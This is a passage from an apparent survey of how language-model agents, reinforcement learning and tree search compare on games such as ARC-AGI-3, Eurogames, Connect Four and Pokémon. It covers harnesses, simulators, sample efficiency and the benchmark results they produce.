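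GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules much more precisely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a shorthand that the model invented as it played. In a game of adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as an ordered plan for the parts in colours 8 and 10. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or gave the turn number with the player's position, load and direction. These notes are between a plan in words and a program. They describe the situation and the rules exactly enough to reason from, but a computer can't run them, so the model still has to work out the consequences itself.

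Memory mattered more than the amount of thinking per turn. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with no reasoning effort. With the standard harness, its best score was 62.7 percent, at maximum effort. At maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

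### Is seeing the board the hard part?

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), Banwait argues that these games test perception more than planning. The usual input is a table of 4,096 numbers, and a model may fail to see from it that two cells touch or that a wall encloses a room. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game, which people finish in about 10 actions. Given the raw numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write Python.

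This was a single trial on one level. In a second test, Banwait briefed the model on a difficult level, and it then succeeded in 6 actions. The briefing explained the game's mechanics and the role of each object as well as the layout, so it supplied much of the world model. The result therefore fits equally well with the view that inferring the rules is the hard part.

Banwait's full system supports the same conclusion. It computes the layout of the board with ordinary code, and it reconstructed every cell correctly on 23 games that were not used to design it. However, its guesses about what the objects did were right only 6 to 50 percent of the time. On the public games, it reached 59.4 percent efficiency in a run without the written briefing and 63.5 percent in a run with it. On the hidden games, the full system scored 16.53 using an open model on a single graphics processor, far above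 the 1.21 of an earlier competition winner. Still, a correct picture of the board left most of the problem unsolved.

*ARC-AGI-3* rejects the perception view because Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough once it had the right strategy. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0 percent on its own and 97.1 percent with a hand-built harness, using the same input format. This isn't conclusive either, since such a harness may interpret some of the grid for the model, and Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on another game with and without the harness. Astra's results are stronger evidence, because the improvement from 62.7 to 99.9 percent came from a harness that changed what the model could remember between turns. Poor perception probably made weaker models waste many actions, and may still do so for small ones, but it can't explain that improvement.

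### When is a program worth writing?

Tycho, a system by Lehmann and colleagues, lets a language model write a simulator for each game while it plays. The simulator is a Python program with four required functions, which set up the state from a level's first frame, apply an action, draw the resulting grid, and check whether the level is ongoing, complete or failed. The harness replays the recorded moves through the program and reports any mismatch. A planner can then search for a sequence of actions that completes the level in the simulator.

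A level from a run with GPT-5.6 Sol shows what simulation adds to reasoning in words. The program's rules had every piston extending downwards. A search of all 6,888 states reachable under those rules found no way to win, so something in the rules had to be wrong. The agent guessed that pistons extend away from whatever they are attached to. Under this new rule, it found a plan whose first move would also test the guess. The guess was right, and the agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

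In July 2026, Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies for using such programs. Claude Opus 4.8 played all 25 public games once under each policy. In the first, the agent reasoned directly. In the second, it could write and edit the program itself. In the third, it could ask a separate language-model agent, the builder, to write and edit the program. In the fourth, the harness called the builder automatically whenever the program failed a check, at the start of a level, or after a fatal mistake.

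| Policy | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Predictions that matched the next frame | Actions with a working program available | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 79.07 | 157 | | | $6,110 |
| Agent writes the program | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | 89.3% | $7,660 |
| Agent asks for a program | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 83.5% | about $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 52.0% | about $9,020 |

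Most of the improvement came without a dedicated simulator. Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 on the same public games in the foundation's standard harness. Tycho's direct reasoning setup added a searchable record of every move, a workspace for notes and the ability to run Python, which raised the score to 79.07. The best use of a simulator added another 9.42 points. Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games to test how much this gain depended on which games were chosen, and the 95 percent interval ran from about 4 to 16 points.

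Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but scored lower than either policy that left the choice to the agent. One possible reason is that a program can predict every movement and still have the wrong goal. This happened in the game sk48, under the policy in which the agent asks for a program. The builder's program reproduced the observed moves exactly, but no level had yet ended, so the builder had no evidence of what counted as winning. It guessed goals from symbols on the screen, and the agent followed long plans to each of them. After 314 actions, the agent hadn't completed a level.

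But sk48 can't explain automatic repair's lower score, because automatic repair completed all eight levels of that game. Its programs also predicted 78 percent of level completions, against about 20 percent for the other two policies. The last two columns of the table suggest that automatic repair scored lower because it used too many model calls. It called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 when the agent decided, and five of its seven unfinished games used up their allowance of model calls. A working program was available for only about half of its actions, and the agent followed the builder's advice exactly in only 57 percent of cases. The ranking might also be due to chance, since each policy had only one run and automatic repair trailed the best policy by 5.43 points, with zero well inside the interval for that difference.

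Two stronger models then played under the policy of asking for a program, and both scored 100. After the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's final programs reproduced every observed move on 99.5 percent of levels, compared with 82 percent for Claude Opus 5's. Opus 5 still needed 14.5 percent fewer actions than Sol. An agent needs its simulator to be right about the choice it is making, and many of the details a program gets wrong don't affect that choice.

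### The same comparison with newer models

In November, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and three runs of each combination. They had also changed the harness so that an agent could commit to several actions at once and stop if an observation contradicted the program. Every combination averaged at least 98.68, and the agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. The policies still differed only in number of actions and cost, and the table gives the average of each for a full set of 25 games.

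| Model | Direct reasoning | Agent writes the program | Agent asks for a program | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 actions, $26 | 6,623, $35 | 6,531, $91 | 6,516, $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014, $49 | 6,763, $62 | 6,449, $161 | 6,277, $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301, $142 | 8,092, $146 | 8,247, $134 | 7,050, $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306, $164 | 7,234, $158 | 7,177, $160 | 6,791, $449 |

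The human baseline for these games is 17,135 actions, and the shortest known solution takes 5,499. The two GPT models used the simulator whenever they had the option, and with a builder they used about 5 percent fewer actions per game. The Claude models almost never used it. They called the builder once in the twelve runs where a program was optional, so their results in the middle two columns are close to repeats of direct reasoning. When the harness required them to use the simulator, Fable 5.2 used 12 to 14 percent fewer actions than under the other policies, and Opus 5.5 used 6 percent fewer than with direct reasoning.

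For GPT-6.2 Astra, automatic repair cost $286 more than direct reasoning and saved 737 actions, or about 39 cents per action. That is poor value in a game that anyone can restart, but it would be very good value for an agent whose actions use up laboratory samples or send payments.

The agents that reasoned directly may also have simulated outcomes, since they could think through consequences before each move and write their own search code. The experiment therefore measures how much a dedicated, checked simulator improves on what a strong model does unprompted. The games were also public before these models came out, and Lehmann and colleagues had developed Tycho on them. On harder or unseen games, the policies' results could differ again.

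### Does training a model to predict make it act better?

If simulating outcomes helps agents, training them to predict their environment may help too. Several methods reward a model for correctly describing the next observation, and task success usually rises afterwards. In a September 2026 audit, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues tested whether the correct predictions cause this improvement.

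Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B were trained with GRPO, each with a different reward. The first was rewarded for predictions that resembled the true next observation, the second for predictions that resembled an observation from an unrelated moment, and the third according to a coin flip. The table shows results in ALFWorld, a household text game, with the available actions listed in the prompt.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 |
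|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The model trained on mismatched observations was much worse at prediction, but it still showed almost nine tenths of the gain in single-attempt success. The model trained on coin flips showed nearly three quarters of the gain. When the prompt didn't list the actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three, succeeding in 9.0 percent of single attempts, compared with 14.5 percent for mismatched observations and 14.3 percent for coin flips.

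A coin flip contains no information about the household, so the gain must come from something else in the training. Che and colleagues found that all the trained copies compared alternatives more often and repeated themselves less. In the untrained model, 63 percent of steps produced no action the game could carry out, and training cut this to between 14 and 20 percent whatever the reward. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to issue valid commands, which a stronger model would already do. The audit shows that a rise in success after prediction training is weak evidence that prediction caused it.

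The audit concerns what a model learns from predicting, not whether it should write a prediction before it acts. In *Internalizing the Future* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to write a short account of what will probably happen before each action, along with a percentage chance that the plan will succeed. The percentage is a written counterpart of Q(s, a), the 8.1 in a Q-learner's table.

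When Zhang and colleagues simply fine-tuned a model on examples in this format, it learned to write plausible forecasts that often had little to do with what followed. So they intervened earlier, in a large round of training on recorded tasks that comes between general text training and fine-tuning. They inserted summaries of what happened next into the records, together with another language model's estimate of the chance of success. Fine-tuning then taught the model when to write such forecasts, and reinforcement learning rewarded accurate ones. For a stated chance q, the reward was

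I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance is p, the average reward is highest at q = p, so the model does best by being honest. A model that succeeds half the time averages 0.25 if it writes 50 percent and 0.16 if it writes 80 percent.

The table gives average scores on seven sets of search questions and three years of a mathematics competition. All the versions finished their training with reinforcement learning.

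| Records in the earlier training | What the model writes before acting | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No forecast | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary | Outcome and chance of success | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| With futures added | No forecast | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| With futures added | Outcome only | 48.7 | 27.7 |
| With futures added | Outcome and chance of success | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| With futures added, forecasts also rewarded | Outcome and chance of success | 50.6 | 29.5 |

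Seeing futures in training didn't help a model that acted without writing forecasts. Writing forecasts added 3.9 points on search questions for the model that had seen futures, but only 0.9 for the one that hadn't. The model's written estimate of its chance of success helped little until the final stage rewarded accurate estimates. The total gain is modest for such a demanding procedure, since an earlier method without the special records reached 48.4 on search and 28.6 on mathematics.

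Forecasts also give a model more text to work with before it acts, which could help even if the forecasts are wrong. Training another copy on futures from unrelated tasks, as in Che and colleagues' mismatched condition, would show how much of the 3.9 points depends on accurate forecasts.

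## Which does best on the same tasks?

Most experiments so far have compared language agents only with each other. A few also include reinforcement learning or tree search, and no approach wins all of them. On a set of grid puzzles, the best agent was a small language model trained to imitate expert moves. In ten modern board games, the strongest language agents scored far higher than a general-purpose tree search. In Connect Four, however, three slightly older language models lost every game to a search of this kind. In Pokémon battles, specialised agents that use reinforcement learning or search have done better than language agents.

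The agents in these tests also differ in what they see, what they have practised and whether they can run a simulator. A few comparisons change only one of these, which makes them more informative than the overall rankings.

### Grid puzzles

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) compares agents on 37 tasks set on small grids. In one, a longer version of the start room, the agent has to collect a gold key, open a gold door, collect a red key and open a red door to reach the goal. In others, it pushes boxes onto targets, works out a hidden rule or herds sheep into a pen. Each task has four difficulty levels, and a generator creates a new layout for every episode. Each agent plays 25 episodes of every task at every level, for a total of 3,700.

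Returns in different tasks aren't comparable, so Berseth converts them to an "oracle-normalized score":

(agent's return − random agent's return) / (oracle's return − random agent's return)

The oracle is a program that solves one particular task, usually almost perfectly, using functions that read the map and find paths. In the start room, a random agent averages 4.55 and the oracle gets 8.1. An agent that picks the key 90 percent of the time averages 7.39, which gives a score of 0.8. An agent that always takes the coin scores −1.

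The table shows four of the agents. Qwen3.5-4B is an open language model with 4 billion parameters. The fine-tuned version was trained on 250,000 examples of the move an oracle made in a given situation, without any reasoning. The PPO agents were trained from scratch for 2 million steps.

| Agent | Navigation | Planning | Reasoning | Memory | Generalization | Multi-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
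| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.445 | 0.413 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 mini, unmodified | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.131 | 0.348 | 0.437 | 0.150 | 0.309 |
| PPO | 0.250 | 0.402 | 0.191 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.432 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified | 0.223 | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.228 |

The fine-tuned model leads in four of the six categories, GPT-5 mini leads in generalization and PPO leads in the multi-agent tasks. The 95 percent intervals for the overall score are 0.38 to 0.52 for the fine-tuned model and 0.21 to 0.37 for PPO. GPT-5 mini's score is well inside PPO's interval, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance. Their order also depends on the weighting, because the overall score counts each category equally even though there are nine planning tasks and three generalization tasks. If every task counted equally, GPT-5 mini would get about 0.301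 and PPO about 0.295.

PPO solved more of the easy tasks than GPT-5 mini (61 percent against 49 percent) but fewer of the hardest ones (10 percent against 19 percent). This fits the earlier account of delayed reward, since a PPO agent learns little from a task it almost never completes by chance.

Writing a few sentences of reasoning before each move multiplied the scores of the unmodified Qwen models, which had not trained on the tasks, by between 3 and 10. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.023 to 0.228. After fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it. Fine-tuning had taught it to choose a move directly from the situation, so it no longer needed the sentences. But its training examples contained no reasoning, so it could not learn from them to use reasoning well. Examples with good explanations might have produced a different result.

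### What the puzzle scores can't show

The three leading agents differed in their training. The fine-tuned model learned by copying oracles, programs that could already solve each task, so much of the planning behind its moves happened in those programs. PPO learned good moves by trial and error, and GPT-5 mini had no practice on the tasks.

PPO had its own advantages. Berseth trained a separate policy for each task at each level, 148 in all, whereas a single language model had to play all of them. PPO also received extra rewards for partial progress. In shorter runs of 500,000 steps, it scored 0.226 with these rewards and 0.074 without. More training would probably not have changed the ranking much, because success rates had nearly stopped rising by the end of the longer runs.

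The agents also received different inputs. PPO received small greyscale pictures, while the language models read a grid of text characters. Input format can affect even a single model's score. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 when it read the grid and 0.181 when it read a description in sentences, a difference about twice the gap between GPT-5 mini and PPO.

PPO also had more memory than the language models. It received the last four pictures, which show where a sheep or a pursuer is heading, while the language models received only the current situation and kept no notes between steps. This may explain part of PPO's lead in the multi-agent tasks, but probably not most of it, because the fine-tuned model also received only the current situation and scored 0.348 there, more than twice GPT-5 mini's score. Practice against the same scripted characters seems a more likely explanation.

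Berseth also reports that GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved the hard versions of five reasoning tasks, such as colouring a graph so that no neighbours match. He takes this as a sign that prompting alone can't produce systematic search, but the experiment is too restrictive to support that. Each reply could contain at most 100 tokens, which is too few to search many possibilities, and all three were the cheaper models of their generation. The models also had no memory between steps, and even GPT-6 Astra did much worse in ARC-AGI-3 when its memory was limited.

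### Ten board games

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in better harnesses. Eurogames are strategy board games in which players build up resources and compete for limited opportunities. The researchers ran 480 three-player matches across ten of these games, with 12 combinations of model and harness. An agent's score is the percentage of opponents it finishes ahead of, with half credit for ties, so an average agent gets 50.

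They also measured three players that use no language model. One moved at random. Another rated the available moves with a fixed set of rules for each game. The third used the same ratings inside a Monte Carlo tree search, with up to 1,024 simulations per decision and a target of 30 seconds. Each played 60 matches, six per game, against two language agents at a time. The game setups, opponents and seats were the same for all three.

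| Game | Fixed rules | Fixed rules plus tree search | GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 50.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 |
| Century: Spice Road | 0.0 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Wingspan | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Azul | 8.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Harmonies | 0.0 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Carcassonne | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.2 |
| 7 Wonders | 8.3 | 16.7 | 75.0 |
| The Castles of Burgundy | 8.3 | 41.7 | 87.5 |
| Brass: Birmingham | 16.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
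| Ark Nova | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | 10.0 | 44.6 | 75.6 |

The first two columns come close to isolating the effect of planning. Adding search to the same ratings raised the average from 10.0 to 44.6. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the player with fixed rules also made a random move about one time in ten.)

The best language agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenCode harness, averaged 75.6, with a 95 percent interval of 69.7 to 81.3. It outscored the search even though it had only its own view of the table and a list of legal actions, while the search could run the game's simulator directly. Its lead may come from evaluating positions better, since the search relied on simple hand-written ratings. A search with a learned value function, like MuZero's, could have done much better, but the study didn't include one.

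It isn't clear why the search did so well in some games and so badly in others. Game length doesn't explain it, since Brass and Wingspan both take nearly 400 decisions per match, yet the search scored 83.3 in Brass and 0 in Wingspan. Hidden cards may matter, since the search has to guess what its opponents hold. Three of its four worst games rely heavily on private hands, but so does Brass, its best. With only six matches per game, some of the variation is surely luck.

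Whether a language agent beats this search depends on which model it uses. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4, Terra 50.2 and Luna 29.6. The search would fall between Terra and Luna, and five of the 12 language agents scored below it. The harness also affects the score. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58.3 in OpenCode and 70.2 in Qwen Code, a difference of 11.9 points with an interval of 3.2 to 20.5. It cost roughly $48 per match in Qwen Code, compared with $15 in OpenCode.

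### Connect Four and Nim

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 on a simpler game, Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. Each model won all ten of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all ten against a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations per move.

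A model with ten losses and no wins could still have a true win rate of up to 28 percent. Pooling the three models' results lowers that limit to about 11 percent, so the search was clearly stronger.

The games were also short. The models made 10.3 moves on average before losing, while perfect play by both sides lasts 41 moves in total. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models already fail in the opening, but a simpler explanation may be that they overlook immediate threats. GLM-5.2 lost after about six of its own moves, and the fastest possible loss takes three or four. To lose that quickly, a player has to leave a line of three unblocked or let the opponent make two threats at once, and a search that looks a few moves ahead rarely misses either.

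The same models had the advantage in Nim. Players take objects from piles, which here start with 1, 3, 5 and 7. For most of the game, the best move follows from a formula. We can write each pile as a sum of different powers of two, so that 3 is 2 + 1, 5 is 4 + 1 and 7 is 4 + 2 + 1. Across the four piles, 1 appears four times, 2 twice and 4 twice. When all the counts are even, the player about to move will lose against a perfect opponent, so a good player leaves even counts after every turn.

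Each model played 100 games against a tree search with 1,000 simulations. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100, GLM-5.2 won 94 and GPT-5.4 won 86. In half of those games the search moved second and could have forced a win. The search has to estimate each move's value from random play, but a model that knows the formula doesn't need to look ahead. Connect Four has no formula that simple, so a player has to check how the threats develop.

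Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe to test whether the models depended on familiar wording. In one version, players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit on a three-by-three grid in which every line adds up to 15. Some smaller models played worse with some disguises, but not in a consistent pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly throughout. The wording therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. But they disguised only tic-tac-toe and Nim, and a Connect Four board has 42 squares to keep track of instead of nine.

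These results are compatible with those from the board-game arena. The arena's best model was newer and played in a full harness, while Rada and Lisý asked for each move with a single call. Search was also easier in Connect Four, where 5,000 simulations cover the seven possible moves thoroughly and playing on at random soon produces a winner. A Eurogame has far more possibilities, and most of an early move's benefit comes much later.

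### Pokémon battles

Pokémon battles are the best-studied case in which a learned policy, a search-based program and language agents all play the same kind of game. Researchers run them on Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator with thousands of daily players. Each player has a team of six creatures and sees the opponent's team only as the battle reveals it. Each turn, both players choose at the same time to attack or switch creatures. The rules differ between "generations", which correspond to releases of the original games.

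*PokeLLMon* (2024), an early language agent, won 48.6 percent of 105 Pokémon battles against human players (95 percent confidence interval: about 39 to 58 percent). Later projects tested their own agents against it.

In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) built Metamon, a model-free agent that learned from records of 475,000 human battles and then from battles between versions of itself. Its largest networks have 200 million parameters and choose moves without search. The network learned policies for several discount factors at once, and those that gave more weight to distant rewards won more often, so it had learned to take long-term results into account.

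Metamon's best version had an estimated 64 to 80 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen human opponent, depending on the generation, which put it in the top tenth of active players. Grigsby and colleagues also matched their agents against Foul Play, a search engine with its own simulator, for 300 battles in each of the first four generations. Metamon won more often than Foul Play in the first two, where battles are longest, and about as often in the other two. A policy that never explicitly looks ahead can therefore match a strong search engine if it has had enough relevant practice.

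*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) takes the opposite approach and puts a language model inside a search, with no extra training. The model suggests moves, predicts the opponent's replies and scores the positions that the simulator reaches. The agent then picks the move with the best result against the opponent's strongest predicted reply, a method called minimax search. The table shows how often several agents beat Abyssal, a rule-based player, in ninth-generation Pokémon battles.

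| Agent | Language model | Wins, each player's own team | Wins, identical teams and simpler rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PokéChamp | GPT-4o | 84% | 90% |
| PokéChamp | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 83% |
| One-step simulation only | None | 44% | 56% |
| PokéLLMon | GPT-4o | 40% | 60% |

GPT-4o without search and simulation without a language model did about equally well, and the combination did much better than either. If each pair played only the minimum of 25 matches, the confidence interval for the win rate would be about 65 to 94 percent for PokéChamp with GPT-4o and about 23 to 59 percent for PokéLLMon, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. With identical teams, a small model with search also did better than a much larger one without it. PokéChamp had some extra help, because one of the moves it considered each turn was a switch recommended by Abyssal.

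PokéChamp beat PokéLLMon in 76 percent of their games when both used GPT-4o. Against humans, it won 76 percent of the games it finished but lost about a third of all its games by running out of time, so its overall win rate was about 51 percent. Not counting losses on time, the researchers estimate that it would rank in the top 10 to 30 percent of players.

The results don't establish that Metamon is stronger, because the two systems were tested on different generations of the game. Both played PokéLLMon, but those results don't settle the question either. Metamon beat PokéLLMon easily over 75 battles in each early generation, but battles in those generations are long, which puts PokéLLMon at a disadvantage.

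*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition that included both approaches, with more than 100 teams across two tracks and over 100,000 battles. The organisers included the groups behind Metamon and PokéChamp. In the battles, specialised reinforcement learning and search dominated the language-model approaches. The organisers also offered a version with almost unlimited thinking time because language models couldn't keep up with the normal clock. The published ratings for the baseline agents don't show how large the gap was, because they compare learned policies only with each other and language agents only with each other.

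The language models in that competition are now about a year old. In the newer *Porimon* study, Zhuo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 battles with GPT-5.6 Luna, 500 for each pair of players. Their agent beat a PokéLLMon agent using the same model by a margin equivalent to winning about 55 percent of the time. Giving it exact damage calculations and more details about each creature helped in one of two tests, while notes from earlier battles made no clear difference. They didn't test it against a trained policy like Metamon, and they switched off the model's reasoning to save money. Luna also came only tenth of 12 in the board-game arena, so these results are weak evidence of how a leading model that reasons before each move would do against a specialist.

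## How much experience does each need?

The Q-learner in the start room needs about sixty episodes to value the key correctly, while an agent that plans with a model needs one trip to the chest. In larger environments, the advantage of a model depends on how the model-free agent uses its data. Language agents can need less interaction than either, but they have already learned from a lot of text.

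### What a model saves in theory

The clearest results cover a simplified setting. There are N combinations of state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can sample the outcome of any combination as often as it likes, without having to walk there first. In 2013, Azar, Munos and Kappen proved that an agent that estimates a model from such samples and plans with it can find every optimal value to within ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is proportional to

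N / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

and no method can do better in the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning can need 1/(1 − γ) times as many, which is a hundred times as many at γ = 0.99. The extra factor comes from the "max" in its update, which makes it overvalue actions, as in the room with many levers.

The agent can do this with a fairly inaccurate model. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, N is 4,000 and the model contains 4 million probabilities, but the number of samples needed grows only with N. The agent needs an accurate estimate of the average value of the possible next states, not of each probability.

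A model-free agent can also reach this limit. In 2019, Martin Wainwright showed that a version of Q-learning needs no more data than the model-based agent, again apart from logarithmic factors. This version stores only values and regularly averages its updates over a large batch of samples.

The advantage can be far larger when the environment has a structure that a model can exploit. Suppose a room has 20 switches, and each switch's next position depends only on its current position and that of one neighbour. A model needs 20 small rules, and every step provides evidence about all of them. But the value of a state may depend on the combination of all 20 switches, and there are about a million combinations. Wen Sun and four co-authors proved in 2019 that in some environments of this kind, the number of episodes a model-free agent needs grows exponentially with episode length, while a model-based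 agent avoids this growth. Their proof assumes that the model-free agent's only information about a state is the values that its candidate value functions assign to it. A deep network that takes the switch positions as input has more information, so the result may not apply to it.

Both results depend on getting more out of each observation. The Q-learner's first walk down the passage is wasted, because it doesn't yet know what the chest is worth. A model-based agent records that the passage leads to the chest, and can use that once it knows what the chest contains. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in agents like Dreamer, the policy trains on imagined trajectories and so relies less on real ones. A replay buffer gives a model-free agent some of the same benefit.

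### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of learning from little data is Atari 100K. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes its rules. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, and each action normally lasts four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Researchers then scale its score in each game as

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

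so 100 percent means human level. The table combines figures from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), *NASDAQ* (2026) and *DyMoDreamer* (2025). The last column averages only the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of a few extreme games.

| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
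| BBF | Model-free | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| SPR | Model-free | | | 43% |
| DreamerV3 | Model-based | 125% | 49% | 54% |
| DIAMOND | Model-based | 146% | 37% | |
| DyMoDreamer | Model-based | 157% | 71% | |

The model-free BBF does best here, although it simulates nothing. It replays old data very heavily and periodically resets parts of its network to avoid overfitting to that data. The model-based EfficientZero V2, which runs a tree search with a learned model before every action, held the overall record in July 2025.

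PPO, also model-free, shows how much learning efficiency depends on reusing data. It collects a batch, makes a few updates and discards it. On a larger set of Atari games with 2.5 million actions each, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a middle-half average of 2 percent for PPO and 146 percent for DreamerV3. PPO was still close to random play after 25 times as many actions as BBF used to reach human level.

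It is generous to call even BBF "human level", since it beats the human score in only 12 of the 26 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that BBF averages 1,092 points in Alien, compared with 7,128 for a human, which is about 13 percent on the scale above.

The theory assumes that agents can sample any state, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding rewards, which the game Freeway illustrates. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side, which random play almost never achieves. DreamerV3 scored 0, compared with 30 for the human. An agent can't use a world model to learn to pursue a reward that never appeared in its experience.

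Reusing each observation many times takes extra computation, so if a simulator takes little computation to run, collecting more data may be better. In *Beyond the Rainbow*, Clark et al. (2025) trained a model-free agent on 200 million frames per game, 500 times the Atari 100K allowance, in 12 hours on a desktop computer. Its middle-half average over 60 games was 760 percent.

### Three years of Pokémon Red

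Pokémon Red, a 1996 adventure game, is much longer than anything on Atari. The player walks between towns, trains a team of creatures and fights eight gym leaders. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. Each training run took about 36 hours with 32 copies of the game running at once. After training, the main agent reached the second gym's city in 85 percent of episodes, but it took about 25,300 button presses to get there, compared with 11,200 for skilled human players.

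Progress in the story was too rare a reward to learn from, so Pleines and colleagues added rewards for visiting new places, healing and gaining levels. Without the reward for new places, the agent reached no milestones. Because of the healing reward, agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight almost endless battles against bats, in which both sides kept healing. When agents could choose their first creature, they took Charmander because it was one button press closer than the better choice, Squirtle. The choice matters most in a battle more than 3,000 steps later, and with the discount factor of 0.997 used in training, a reward that far away keeps about 0.01 percent of its value.

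A related project from February 2025 trained an agent to finish the whole game, with scripts to help it through some parts. *Actually Coding the RL System* gives a peak speed of 10,000 steps per second and a training run of 7 hours. At peak speed throughout, the run would have contained about 250 million steps, or slightly more than three years of continuous play. Before that, the developers had spent over a month trying out settings.

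Language agents need far less play. In *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5 won the first badge of Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, in 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The full-game agent could learn to win this badge in just under 30 minutes of training. At peak speed, that is 18 million steps, or 432 million frames, so it needed up to 2,700 times as much play as Opus 5.

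This comparison counts training for Pleines and colleagues' main agent but not for Opus 5. Once trained, their agent won the same badge in about 134,000 frames from a slightly later starting point, so it played about as efficiently as Opus 5. Similarly, *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, from the full-game project, says that an earlier Claude model had most likely seen Pokémon data in training.

### A language model that writes the policy

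Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, ran a more controlled comparison in May 2026. Their method, PromptPO, uses Gemini 3 Pro to write a policy as a Python program. The program chooses the actions, so the language model isn't involved while the agent plays. The method works as follows:

1. Gemini reads Python descriptions of the states, the actions and the reward function. It gets no description of what the actions lead to.
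2. It writes code that will summarise each episode, for example by giving the lowest and highest values of some quantity.
3. It writes ten candidate policies, and the harness runs them all in the environment.
4. It receives the best candidate's returns and summary, and writes a few sentences comparing it with earlier attempts.
5. It writes ten new candidates with this history in its context, and the cycle repeats.

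PromptPO was compared with the best of several model-free algorithms in each of 19 environments. It matched or beat that algorithm's average return in 15 environments and needed less interaction in 14, including 11 where it needed less than a tenth as much.

| Environments | What Gemini wrote | Result against the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random gridworlds | Planning algorithms | Equal return with less interaction, but neither solved two of them |
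| 1 maze with a rolling ball | Proportional controller | Equal return with less interaction |
| 4 robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | Proportional controllers | Less interaction in all, higher return in one |
| 3 simulations of insulin dosing, lockdown policy and motorway traffic | Sets of rules | Less interaction in all, higher return in two |
| 6 tasks of moving simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | Proportional controllers | Lower return in four, equal in two |

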